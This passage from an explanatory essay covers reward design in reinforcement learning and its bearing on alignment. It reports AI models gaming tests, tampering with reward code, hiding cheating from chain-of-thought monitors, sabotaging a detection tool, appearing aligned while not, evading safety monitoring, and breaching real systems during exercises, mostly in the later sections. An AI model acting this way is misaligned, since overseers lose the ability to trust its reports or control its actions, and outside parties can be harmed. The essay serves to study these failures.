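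This spending shows that graded tasks are scarce, but the grader is only one part of an environment. Most of the cost of a copied website is presumably the copying. Coding environments, which are in the greatest demand, have a different shortage. SWE-rebench, a public collection, started from 450,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 30,000 projects. It kept only changes that maintainers had merged and that added or altered tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and an automatic check confirmed three things:

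- At least one test failed before the fix.
- Every test that had failed passed after the fix.
- Every test that had passed before still passed.

Only 21,336 tasks survived, or about 5%. Nobody had to write a reward for them, because the programmers who fixed the bugs had also written the tests. The scarce resource is software that still installs and has suitable tests. Kourabi and Patel believe that companies are buying failed start-ups just to get their private code. Developers can also make new tasks from old software. SWE-smith does this by planting bugs and keeping those that break at least one test. Medicine and law have no ready-made test suites, so tasks in those fields are scarce largely because somebody has to specify the reward by writing a rubric.

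Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of SemiAnalysis) drew a different conclusion from the same market. He argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use, so if models do, they must lack the human ability to learn on the job. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a solved problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next task would need another training set. The reward for each task is simple, but it isn't worth building a training process for every one.

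One reply is that a developer has to teach a skill only once for every copy of the model to have it. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. He has since become more optimistic about AI overall. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030, though he still says that current models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities.

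### Code that passes and code that gets merged

Every SWE-rebench task began with a change that a maintainer had accepted, but the agent's reward depends only on the tests. A maintainer also considers whether a change is easy to read, does more than it needs to, or will cause trouble later. Patch C, which fixed the date bug by rewriting the whole module, earns full reward, but many maintainers would send it back.

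Raghavendra and colleagues' checklist gives a rough idea of how much tests miss. When a patch passed the tests but failed a checklist item, the failure pointed to a real problem just over half the time. Lambert expects human judgement to become more important because tests miss such problems. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a 2025 post in his newsletter Interconnects, he notes that several solutions to a coding problem may all work, and that choosing between them then takes human taste. He thinks RL is more likely to return from verifiable rewards to human preferences than to move on to ever harder checks.

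Outside software too, AI has advanced fastest where a program can check the answer. Kourabi and Patel say developers began with mathematics because it is easy to grade. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Creative writing has no such check. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only a few hundred steps of RL because it didn't trust them for longer. Zhang reports Schulman's complaint that models trained with RL keep reusing the same themes and character names. Readers want varied stories, but a grader that scores one story at a time can't detect repetition across thousands.

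Models can still improve at tasks that have no automatic check. In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts compare a model's work with a human expert's on more than 1,000 professional tasks, such as preparing slides or a tax return. By January 2026, experts rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than the human's about 71% of the time. Developers can train models on expert judgements of work that no program can evaluate, such as a set of slides.

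### Dewey's reward engineering principle

In *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, Dewey (2014) argued that as RL systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the intended behaviour becomes more important and more difficult. Early researchers could mostly ignore the problem because their agents did little beyond their assigned task.

The date library shows why the same reward can become less safe as an agent becomes more general: new abilities can add ways to earn it without fixing the bug. Suppose the reward is 1 if all the tests pass. An agent that can edit only the date-checking function has to earn this reward by changing that function. If it can also edit the tests, it can delete the four that fail. If it can install software, it can replace the program that runs the tests with one that always reports success.

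A more capable agent also has more side effects for its reward to cover, so it needs more constraints. *Reward is not enough* (2022) discusses a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. If the family gets a parakeet or has a toddler, somebody has to check whether the existing constraints on the robot still work and write new ones if they don't.

A flawed reward can do more damage when an agent works autonomously, because nobody is there to notice its mistakes. A programmer who reads every patch can reject one that deletes tests, which limits the damage. If the agent works alone for a week, the reward has to rank everything it might do in that week, and an early mistake can affect all the work that follows.

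Reward design almost certainly becomes more important as agents become more capable, but it may not become more difficult, because general models also make better graders. A designer in 2014 would have had to define "leave unrelated behaviour alone" in code, whereas a designer today can put that sentence in a rubric and a language model will usually apply it sensibly. Whether the overall problem gets harder depends on how well graders keep pace with the agents they grade, including at detecting what an agent conceals.

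### Could a simple reward be enough?

By contrast, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that every ability we count as intelligent can be explained by how it helps an agent get more reward. It claims that a single simple reward will produce many abilities, provided the environment is complex enough that an agent needs them to do well. The designer would not have to reward each ability separately, for example by giving points for identifying objects correctly.

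A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. In Go, researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, also received a reward only for the final result, and it learned all three together and discovered new opening sequences. Silver and colleagues add that the exact reward may not matter much, because a squirrel that maximised survival time or minimised pain would need most of the same abilities.

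If so, careful reward design isn't necessary for making capable agents. But Dewey's principle concerns whether the agent does what people intended, which the argument doesn't address. If many rewards lead to the same abilities, an agent's abilities aren't evidence that its reward was right. A robot that maximises cleanliness might become very capable and lock the family out of the kitchen to keep it clean. A footnote in the paper suggests measuring cleanliness by occasional human inspection, in which case the inspector specifies the reward. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Silver and Sutton later acknowledged that pursuing one reward signal doesn't appear to give people an AI they can steer.

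The argument also requires a rich environment. The rules of Go are enough to generate as many games as a developer has the compute to run, and the squirrel's forest already exists. An office agent has no equivalent until somebody copies the websites and writes the tasks, so even when the reward is simple, building the environment can be most of the work.

### Byrnes and the songbird

*Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay by Byrnes with the same title as the 2022 paper, replies to Silver and colleagues with the example of designing the brain of a young bird that needs to learn to sing. The brain already contains a circuit that rates each song. The bird learns by RL during its lifetime, and the designer has to choose the reward.

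Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, a beginner's song rates 0.1, and a session of foraging gives a reward of 0.5. If the reward for singing equals the song's rating, the bird chooses foraging and never improves. The designer could instead reward practice more when the song is worse, by setting the reward to 1 minus the rating. A beginner then gets 0.9 for practising and keeps at it, but the same signal also rewards wrong notes. Rewarding improvement doesn't work either, because a slow learner that goes from 0.10 to 0.11 gets only 0.01, although it needs practice most.

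Byrnes reports that evolution solved the problem with two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides how to spend time gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

A far-sighted bird might manage with a single reward, since practice now leads to better songs later and the return includes later rewards. But it would first have to learn that practice improves its songs, and a bird that has never sung well has no experience to learn this from. The example is therefore partly about exploration and about linking an action to its distant results. Byrnes proposes changing the reward because that is easier than giving the bird foresight.

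A second example concerns perception. Ned is camping when he hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If the bad experience adjusted every part of his brain to make such experiences less likely, he might become less keen on camping, which would be useful. He might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognising spiders. Perception therefore has to learn from something other than the main reward, and Byrnes thinks much of the brain learns by predicting its inputs.

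Byrnes's main complaint is that Silver and colleagues don't clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution counts as reward maximisation, reward was obviously enough to produce intelligence, because humans exist. If they mean learning within a lifetime from one reward, Byrnes thinks the claim is mostly false of animals and probably false of AI. He accepts that they might call a system with several kinds of learning a more sophisticated form of RL, but says the paper didn't give him that impression.

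Language models are closer to Byrnes's description, since they learn by prediction before RL begins. After that learning, a simple reward can improve them a lot. R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics with a reward based only on the correctness of its answers and their format.

### Other possible bottlenecks

An agent can't learn from successes it never has. If it solves a task 1% of the time, it needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 0.01%, it needs about 30,000. Developers therefore run more attempts on harder tasks, and Kourabi and Patel say some can run more than 10,000 environments at once. Enough computing power can solve this exploration problem, as long as the agent's success rate isn't zero.

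Better rewards can also help with exploration. Booth and colleagues point out that a reward that exactly matches the true goal is often sparse. In the DoorKey puzzle, for example, the original reward was sparse but specified the goal correctly. Agents almost always failed because they didn't explore well enough, and adding intermediate bonuses to the reward fixed this.

Credit assignment means working out which of an agent's actions led to the result. According to Lambert's post, training runs in 2025 typically used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, while the harder tasks people hoped to train on would take 1 million to 100 million. A single score at the end would then have to guide all those tokens. Lambert leaned towards thinking this wouldn't work without major advances. Based on OpenAI's description of Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports, he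 thought RL had improved individual skills such as browsing, and that prompting and longer running times had combined those skills. He also recalls that many researchers once expected mathematics to need rewards for each step, but that simpler methods won.

The base model also limits RL, because RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. Zhang reports that Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said on the podcast that training on synthetic reasoning before RL gets a model about 80% of the way to where it ends up after RL.

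Computing power is a limit mostly because of its cost. Lambert said in November 2026 that complete, frontier-level post-training was rapidly moving out of reach for researchers with modest resources. Patel's 2025 essay cites Toby Ord's estimate that RL would need about a million times more computing power to give an improvement similar to that between one GPT generation and the next. The estimate is very uncertain because Ord had to piece it together from a few published charts.

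In June 2026, Patel added that a task must be easy to repeat and reset as well as checkable. A coding agent can attempt the date bug a thousand times, with a fresh copy of the library each time. A reader's comment on Patel's 2025 essay gives a good example of a task that can be checked but not repeated. It is easy to tell who won a war, but nobody can send a thousand copies of an agent into a thousand different wars.

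### Telling the explanations apart

Mathematics and bug-fixing tasks are easy to check and easy to repeat, so either advantage could explain the rapid progress on them. Other kinds of task have only one of the two.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to repeat | Proving a stated theorem; fixing a bug that has good tests | Writing a short story; keeping code easy to maintain |
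| Expensive to repeat | Winning a war; choosing a drug that will pass its trial | Running a school well |

If the main limit is the lack of good graders, agents should improve faster at choosing drugs than at writing short stories, because a drug's effects can be measured more reliably than a story's quality. If the main limit is the difficulty of repeated practice, they should improve faster at short stories, because writing a story takes less time than testing a drug. The comparison would be rough, because agents may know more about one subject than the other and may practise on simulated drug trials.

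Training experiments can separate the explanations more cleanly by changing one thing at a time. Xu and colleagues changed the reward by reweighting the tests. Training on the all-or-nothing reward had raised their model's success rate on bug reports by nearly nine percentage points, and the reweighting added almost four more. To test the other explanations, a developer would keep the reward fixed and allow more attempts, start from a stronger base model, or credit individual steps without changing which final result scores best.

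The 2026 results in mathematics show that AI can overcome poor exploration and the difficulty of long chains of reasoning when proofs can be checked and attempts are easy to repeat. Somebody still had to state the conjectures. According to Zhang, Millidge warned that the autonomy to keep setting oneself new goals may be the hardest human ability for AI to reproduce. It is hard to tell from the mathematics results whether checking or repetition matters more, because mathematics allows both.

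Software is a more informative case because maintainability is hard to check, but an agent can practise it as easily as it can practise passing tests. The difficulty of repeating tasks therefore can't explain why an agent does worse at maintainability. In the September 2026 podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Schulman said that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive. He blamed weak judgement and models' inability to check their own work well enough. This fits the view that graders leave out much of what matters, though a weak base model could have the same faults.

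In the same conversation, Millidge described a related possibility, that AI could master everything people put into an environment and still fail to use those skills in the real world. He thinks this is unlikely because skills learned through RL already carry over to some extent. If they carry over far enough, developers won't need a good grader for every kind of work. Developers could check whether ability or reward is the limit by training a stronger base model on the same tests and asking maintainers whether they would merge its patches. If maintainers would merge a larger share of the patches that pass, the old model's ability was at least part of the problem. The reward was the problem if that share rises only when the reward also covers maintainability.

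## How does reward design bear on alignment?

An agent trained on a reward that leaves out maintainability writes messy code. Worse flaws in the reward can produce an agent that deceives its users or breaks into other people's computers. Reward design therefore matters for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Reward design can fail in three ways.

When a reward is wrong, an agent can exploit it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a boat in a racing game that sped in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race. More recently, OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a nerdy personality, but it happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them, OpenAI used its answers to train later models, and several versions kept mentioning goblins.

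The agent can also interfere with the process that produces its reward. Researchers call this reward tampering. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, language models that had learned milder kinds of cheating got access to the code that computed their reward. They rewrote the code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials, although nobody had trained them to.

Finally, the reward can be right while the agent learns a different goal, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for reaching a coin in the video game CoinRun, and in training the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. Similar mistakes happen without RL. Rogero describes models that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospitals had many cases,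 and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, but it is closer to goal misgeneralisation if the labels on the training scans were correct.

All three could happen in the date library. An agent that writes special cases for the four dates in the failing tests exploits a wrong reward, and more tests would stop it. An agent that replaces the program that runs the tests is tampering, and the designer has to put that program out of its reach. An agent that always fixed bugs properly in training may have learned to make tests pass rather than to make code correct. Nobody would notice until it worked on a project with a mistaken test, so the designer has to include such projects in training.

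### Dewey's value learner

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argued that an agent that purely maximises reward will often work at cross-purposes with people. People want a clean house or a working program and arrange for reward to follow from it, but the agent's only goal is the reward. The arrangement holds while the agent has no other way to get reward. A more capable agent has more ways, so it has a reason to break the arrangement and to stop people from repairing it.

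*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two chess agents. One maximises a utility function over board positions, so it tries to reach a winning position. The other maximises reward, so it would try to make its sensors report the highest possible reward, which is called wireheading. The first agent gains nothing from false sensor readings, but someone has to write down its utility function.

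Dewey's value learner doesn't need a designer who knows the right utility function. It considers many candidates and treats what it observes as evidence about which one is right. It then chooses the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the agent observes and does, including its past, and $P(h\mid a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action $a$ now. $U$ is a candidate utility function, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right one, given $h$. For a reward maximiser, the sum of the rewards in $h$ would replace the inner sum.

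*Value learners & wireheading* explains the formula with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and checking where the customer is subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to either place is worth 0.5 on average. Checking first is worth 0.9, because the value learner evaluates each future using the probabilities it would have in that future. If it used its current probabilities for every future, a delivery to either address would still be worth 0.5, so checking first would be worth only 0.4.

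Value learning moves the difficulty of reward design into $P(U\mid h)$, the probability of utility function $U$ given history $h$, because the designer has to define what counts as evidence about human values. Averaging the possible utility functions, weighted by this probability, gives a single number for each history, so a value learner is mathematically the same as an agent with one fixed utility function. If the designer defines $P(U\mid h)$ badly, the agent will maximise the wrong thing as reliably as an agent given the wrong utility function directly.

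Armstrong and colleagues use a formula of the same form, and their example of a child who asks the mother for career advice shows how it can go wrong. If the parent's answer determines the utility function, the agent can influence that function by choosing which parent to ask. The drone can't do this, because looking for the customer doesn't change where the customer is. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing for this difference by asking whether the agent would benefit from a magic button that rewrites people's brains. If it would, the design is unsafe, even if the agent's only job is to pick out the nines in a set of handwritten digits.

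Approximation can also give an agent a reason to sabotage itself, and every real agent has to approximate because none can sum over every possible history. The discussion under the essay gives the example of a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. He takes out a loan that falls due after three years and plans to spend it all on pleasure. But in two years he will care about the repayment, and his worrying will spoil the plan, so he has a reason to make sure his future self doesn't worry. Similarly, an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead has a reason to stop its later self from looking beyond the horizon it has now.

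### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering. An agent can change the reward function, either by editing its code or by influencing the feedback that trains it, or it can corrupt the function's inputs. The paper's examples include a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. Another example is a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains directly, and pressed it so much that they forgot to eat and sleep.

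The running example is a small grid with three rocks and one diamond, which the agent can push. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. An agent that does not change the reward function can get at most 1 per step. If the agent can first reverse the function so that rocks add to its reward, it can push in all three and get 3 per step.

Everitt and colleagues ask when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that it can tamper and that doing so would raise the reward it observes. They draw diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may influence the second. Tampering with the reward function can increase the reward the agent is maximising only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through the reward function, to that reward. If the design breaks every such chain, the agent has no incentive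 to tamper, however capable it becomes. Because the arrows show only possible influences, the diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

One way to break the chain is to have the agent score imagined futures with its current reward function. In the grid, reversing the function would lead the agent to push in three rocks, which the current function scores at −3, so reversing it is a bad plan. But this agent may also resist users who try to correct a mistaken reward function, because the correction would make it behave worse by its current standard. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that plans as if its reward function will never change, so it has no reason to cause or prevent a change. For corrupted inputs, they suggest basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw sensor readings, so that a blocked camera doesn't help an agent that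 knows the camera is blocked.

These results concern agents that maximise the objective the designer gives them. Everitt and colleagues do not address whether training produces such agents.

### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Turner argued that training mostly doesn't produce agents that seek reward, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those are usually about the task. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Someone who loves pizza for its own sake is not a reward optimiser, because they would choose pizza that triggered no reward in the brain over the reward without the pizza.

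Turner argued that RL agents won't necessarily learn to tamper with their reward, even though tampering often gives the highest reward. Mathematicians have proved that some RL algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but he noted that these proofs assume the agent tries everything. Such an algorithm would eventually send the agent to fetch a drug on the other side of the world if the drug were extremely rewarding. Real agents don't explore like that, and one that tried every action would soon destroy itself. An agent that already cares about putting trash in bins may also foresee that pressing its own reward button would change what it cares about, and so leave the button alone. Turner concluded that designers should stop looking for a reward that is safe to maximise and instead ask what habits of thought each reward builds.

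Critics respond that some RL systems, such as AlphaZero, explicitly search for moves that lead to reward, and that a language model trained with a simple update might learn to plan in a similar way internally. They also argue that whenever the grader is wrong, an agent that understands how it works will outscore an agent that cares about the task, so training will favour the agent that understands the grader. Finally, they argue that RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start because language models have already read about it.

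The evidence is mixed. The models in Anthropic's 2024 experiment almost never tampered with their reward, as Turner would expect. Models often hard-code the answers to tests, but this doesn't settle the question, because it could be a habit of finishing tasks by any available means. Axel Højmark and colleagues designed a more direct test in 2026. According to Rogero, they trained OpenAI's o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and what the grader would reward, then observed what it did when these conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its RL training went on.

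Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace much of the argument, since Turner and the critics mostly disagree about which traits training will select.

### Punishing lies and punishing getting caught

Steven Byrnes, who expects the field to return to agents built mainly on RL, thinks nearly every reward function in use is defective because it depends only on what the agent does and what visibly results. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous, because the agent loses reward only if the grader detects the lie.

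Suppose the coding agent gets 1 for reporting that it has fixed a bug, 0 for admitting that it couldn't, and −1 if the grader catches a false report. If the grader catches a false report with probability $p$, the expected reward for lying is

$$(1-p)\times 1+p\times(-1)=1-2p$$

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for a lie that the grader misses, −1 for a lie that it catches, and 0 for admitting failure. A crude lie that the grader catches 95% of the time has an expected reward of −0.9, while a subtle lie that it catches 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.8. Training will make crude lies rarer and subtle ones more common, and the developer, who sees only the lies the grader catches, may conclude that the agent has become honest. A penalty larger than 9 would make these subtle lies unprofitable, but no penalty works on a lie the grader never catches.

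The argument assumes that the agent learns to tell which lies the grader will catch. It might instead learn a general aversion to lying, which is a simpler rule and would also rule out lies the grader misses. Byrnes expects this to be temporary, because uncaught lies keep earning reward and training gradually teaches the agent the difference. How long that takes probably depends on how often the agent lies successfully in training.

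Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can monitor this chain of thought for signs of cheating. Rogero cites a 2025 OpenAI experiment that made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. The models could learn to keep their intentions out of the chain of thought and continue cheating. Anthropic had a similar problem when a model trained with a reward meant to encourage honesty learned to add excessive disclaimers and caveats.

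Byrnes proposes studying the human brain's built-in reward function, because it is the one kind known to produce compassion and respect for norms, at least sometimes. In his account, this function is located mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it makes pain bad and makes food good when a person is hungry. He thinks it also includes our social instincts, which respond to thoughts as well as to events. For example, people can feel distressed about a friend who is suffering far away, or proud of something that nobody saw them do. The equivalent in an AI system would be a reward computed partly from the model's internal activity, which could penalise an intention to deceive even if the deception would have worked.

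Readers of the essay raised several objections, and the proposal has other weaknesses:

- Neuroscientists don't agree that the brain runs on RL. Byrnes accepts this and says much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define the term. de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle in slides from 2026: reward in people should be simple enough to be an innate signal, but it should also be something that people try to achieve.
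- Byrnes contrasts a person who learns to drive in a week with the billions of dollars spent on self-driving cars. One reader replied that new drivers have years of experience of the world and use roads that engineers designed for human abilities, so the contrast may reveal little about reward functions. The same could be true of compassion, which people learn partly from families and institutions.
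- Another reader pointed out that rewards for language models already include written principles that a second model interprets, although there is little theory about how different rewards would change a model's values.
- Human social instincts also produce cruelty and indifference to outsiders. An AI system with similar instincts might feel compassion for other AI systems and none for people.
- A reward that depends on internal activity needs a tool to read that activity, and training could teach the model to fool the tool, as it can with any other learned reward.

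The last objection seems the most serious, because it applies even if the neuroscience succeeds. Byrnes presents his theory of social instincts as a hypothesis that needs much more experimental work, but his criticism of existing rewards doesn't depend on that theory.

### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking is common in current models. Rogero's survey cites an audit by the software company Cursor, in which a model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Asking a model not to cheat may not help much. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, a model cheated on one task 80% of the time, both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat." The rate rose to 95% when the model was told to use only methods that the task's designer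 likely intended. Results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, but their methods of cheating have become more sophisticated.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on coding tasks, which does little harm by itself, can lead a model to much worse behaviour. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work, although they hadn't trained it to do either.

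When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. When asked a simple question about its goals, it planned in its reasoning to appear more aligned than it was in about half of its responses. Ordinary RLHF then made the model behave well in casual chats but left it misaligned on more complex tasks, as Byrnes's argument predicts if the feedback covers mostly chats.

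The most surprising result came from a remedy called inoculation prompting, which added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%.

One explanation is that reward strengthens whatever the model did in response to its instructions. If the model understands that cheating is forbidden, each successful cheat also strengthens a willingness to do forbidden things. If the instructions allow cheating, the same behaviour is obedient, and the RL update is less likely to make the model untrustworthy elsewhere. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why allowing cheating works as a remedy, and that later research found cases in which common remedies hid the misalignment until a particular context triggered it.

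Anthropic researchers who studied inoculation prompting separately found that it is hard to predict which wording will work best and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. Inoculation prompting also doesn't make the model better at the task. If the agent learns to special-case four dates with permission, the date library is still broken, so the developer still has to fix the reward.

### Flawed environments and the incidents of 2026

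Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's own RL environments that they knew a model could cheat in. They wanted to know what would happen to a company that didn't try to prevent reward hacking.

The resulting model, which they call Hacker-Opus, attacked other organisations' systems in simulations to steal the answers to a test. In one simulation it did so after describing the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward function, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave dangerous biological advice when a grader would reward it. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations.

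Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when no bad behaviour would earn a high score. Unlike the 2025 model, it showed no sign of sabotaging research, and it didn't try to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current task. Qi and colleagues conclude that it seeks reward on the task at hand. If so, it is close to the reward optimiser that Turner thought unlikely. Its written reasoning fits that conclusion but can't prove it, because a model can write about scores without caring about them for their own sake.

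Anthropic's normal training has had milder versions of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what happened:

- In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. This was the model that padded its answers with disclaimers. They discarded three days of training and changed the environments.
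- By spring, Anthropic was building RL environments faster than its systems could check them. It also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally used the model's chain of thought in training, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning.
- In April, the company froze changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repair.
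- Some flawed environments stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic's repeated mistakes with the chain of thought are evidence that its processes aren't reliable enough for the rate of progress it expects. The essay's account of how the mistakes arose is openly speculative, but the concern is reasonable because a developer who relies on reading a model's reasoning to detect cheating must avoid training the model to disguise that reasoning.

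The most serious incidents happened in tests. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

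In August, Anthropic said that defects in training environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, and that its failure to remove them all probably helped cause the incidents. Hacker-Opus supports this, because it behaved similarly after training on flawed environments and its starting model didn't. But the September investigation found no single root cause. One of the two faults it identified was biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This didn't become more common during RL training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. The other, recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task, is much closer to what Hacker-Opus learned. Flawed environments probably contributed to the incidents, but nobody has shown how much.

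The issue came up again in December 2026, in a debate about whether AI companies should agree to limit pretraining until they can understand and monitor their models better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that the proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, doesn't depend on RL. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to get more out of RL. Training would then rely more on RL, whose flawed environments Anthropic links to the incidents.

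### How serious is the problem?

Paul Christiano has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. Part of the worry is that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, so capable models may learn to exploit flaws in the grading. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp its ball was an early, harmless example.

Anthropic's results give some grounds for optimism. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Adding training environments designed to teach aligned behaviour reduced biased reasoning. New monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other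 incident as severe as the four Anthropic had already identified.

Automated research may speed up the repair of alignment failures. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to fix such failures in models, with encouraging results. However, the failures were narrower than those in real products, and the team didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks. This matters because further training in flawed environments could undo the repair.

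A rate of 30% is still high, and Anthropic says its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One type of monitor, which reads the chain of thought after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems, since Anthropic measured its fixes on models whose tasks people can still mostly check, while Christiano is warning about more capable future models. Neither Hacker-Opus nor the incidents involved a model seeking power beyond its task. But the experiments support Christiano's account of how the danger arises, because training on flawed graders was enough to make a model attack other people's systems for a higher score.

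Better measurements would help, but they face the difficulty Byrnes described. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary behavioural tests gave very little sign that Hacker-Opus was misaligned. A developer who used those tests to check a repair could approve a model that still cheats whenever it finds a grader to satisfy.

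## How much of today's capability comes from reinforcement learning?

Between 2024 and late 2025, most of the measured improvement in OpenAI's models came from what the company did after pretraining, and RL probably accounts for much of that. Pretraining then improved quickly in 2026, so RL's contribution to the newest models is harder to estimate. That contribution can't be reduced to a single percentage, because RL works much better on a well-pretrained model than on a poor one.

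### Holding pretraining constant

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over every token in the test text:

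$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 50%, that token contributes 0.69 to the average, and if it gave 10%, the token contributes 2.30. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 0.904 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 40% on average (using the geometric mean).

RL comes later and doesn't affect this number. If two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, the difference should come mostly from post-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this comparison in December 2026. He set loss against Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A Chinese press account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives these figures:

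| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

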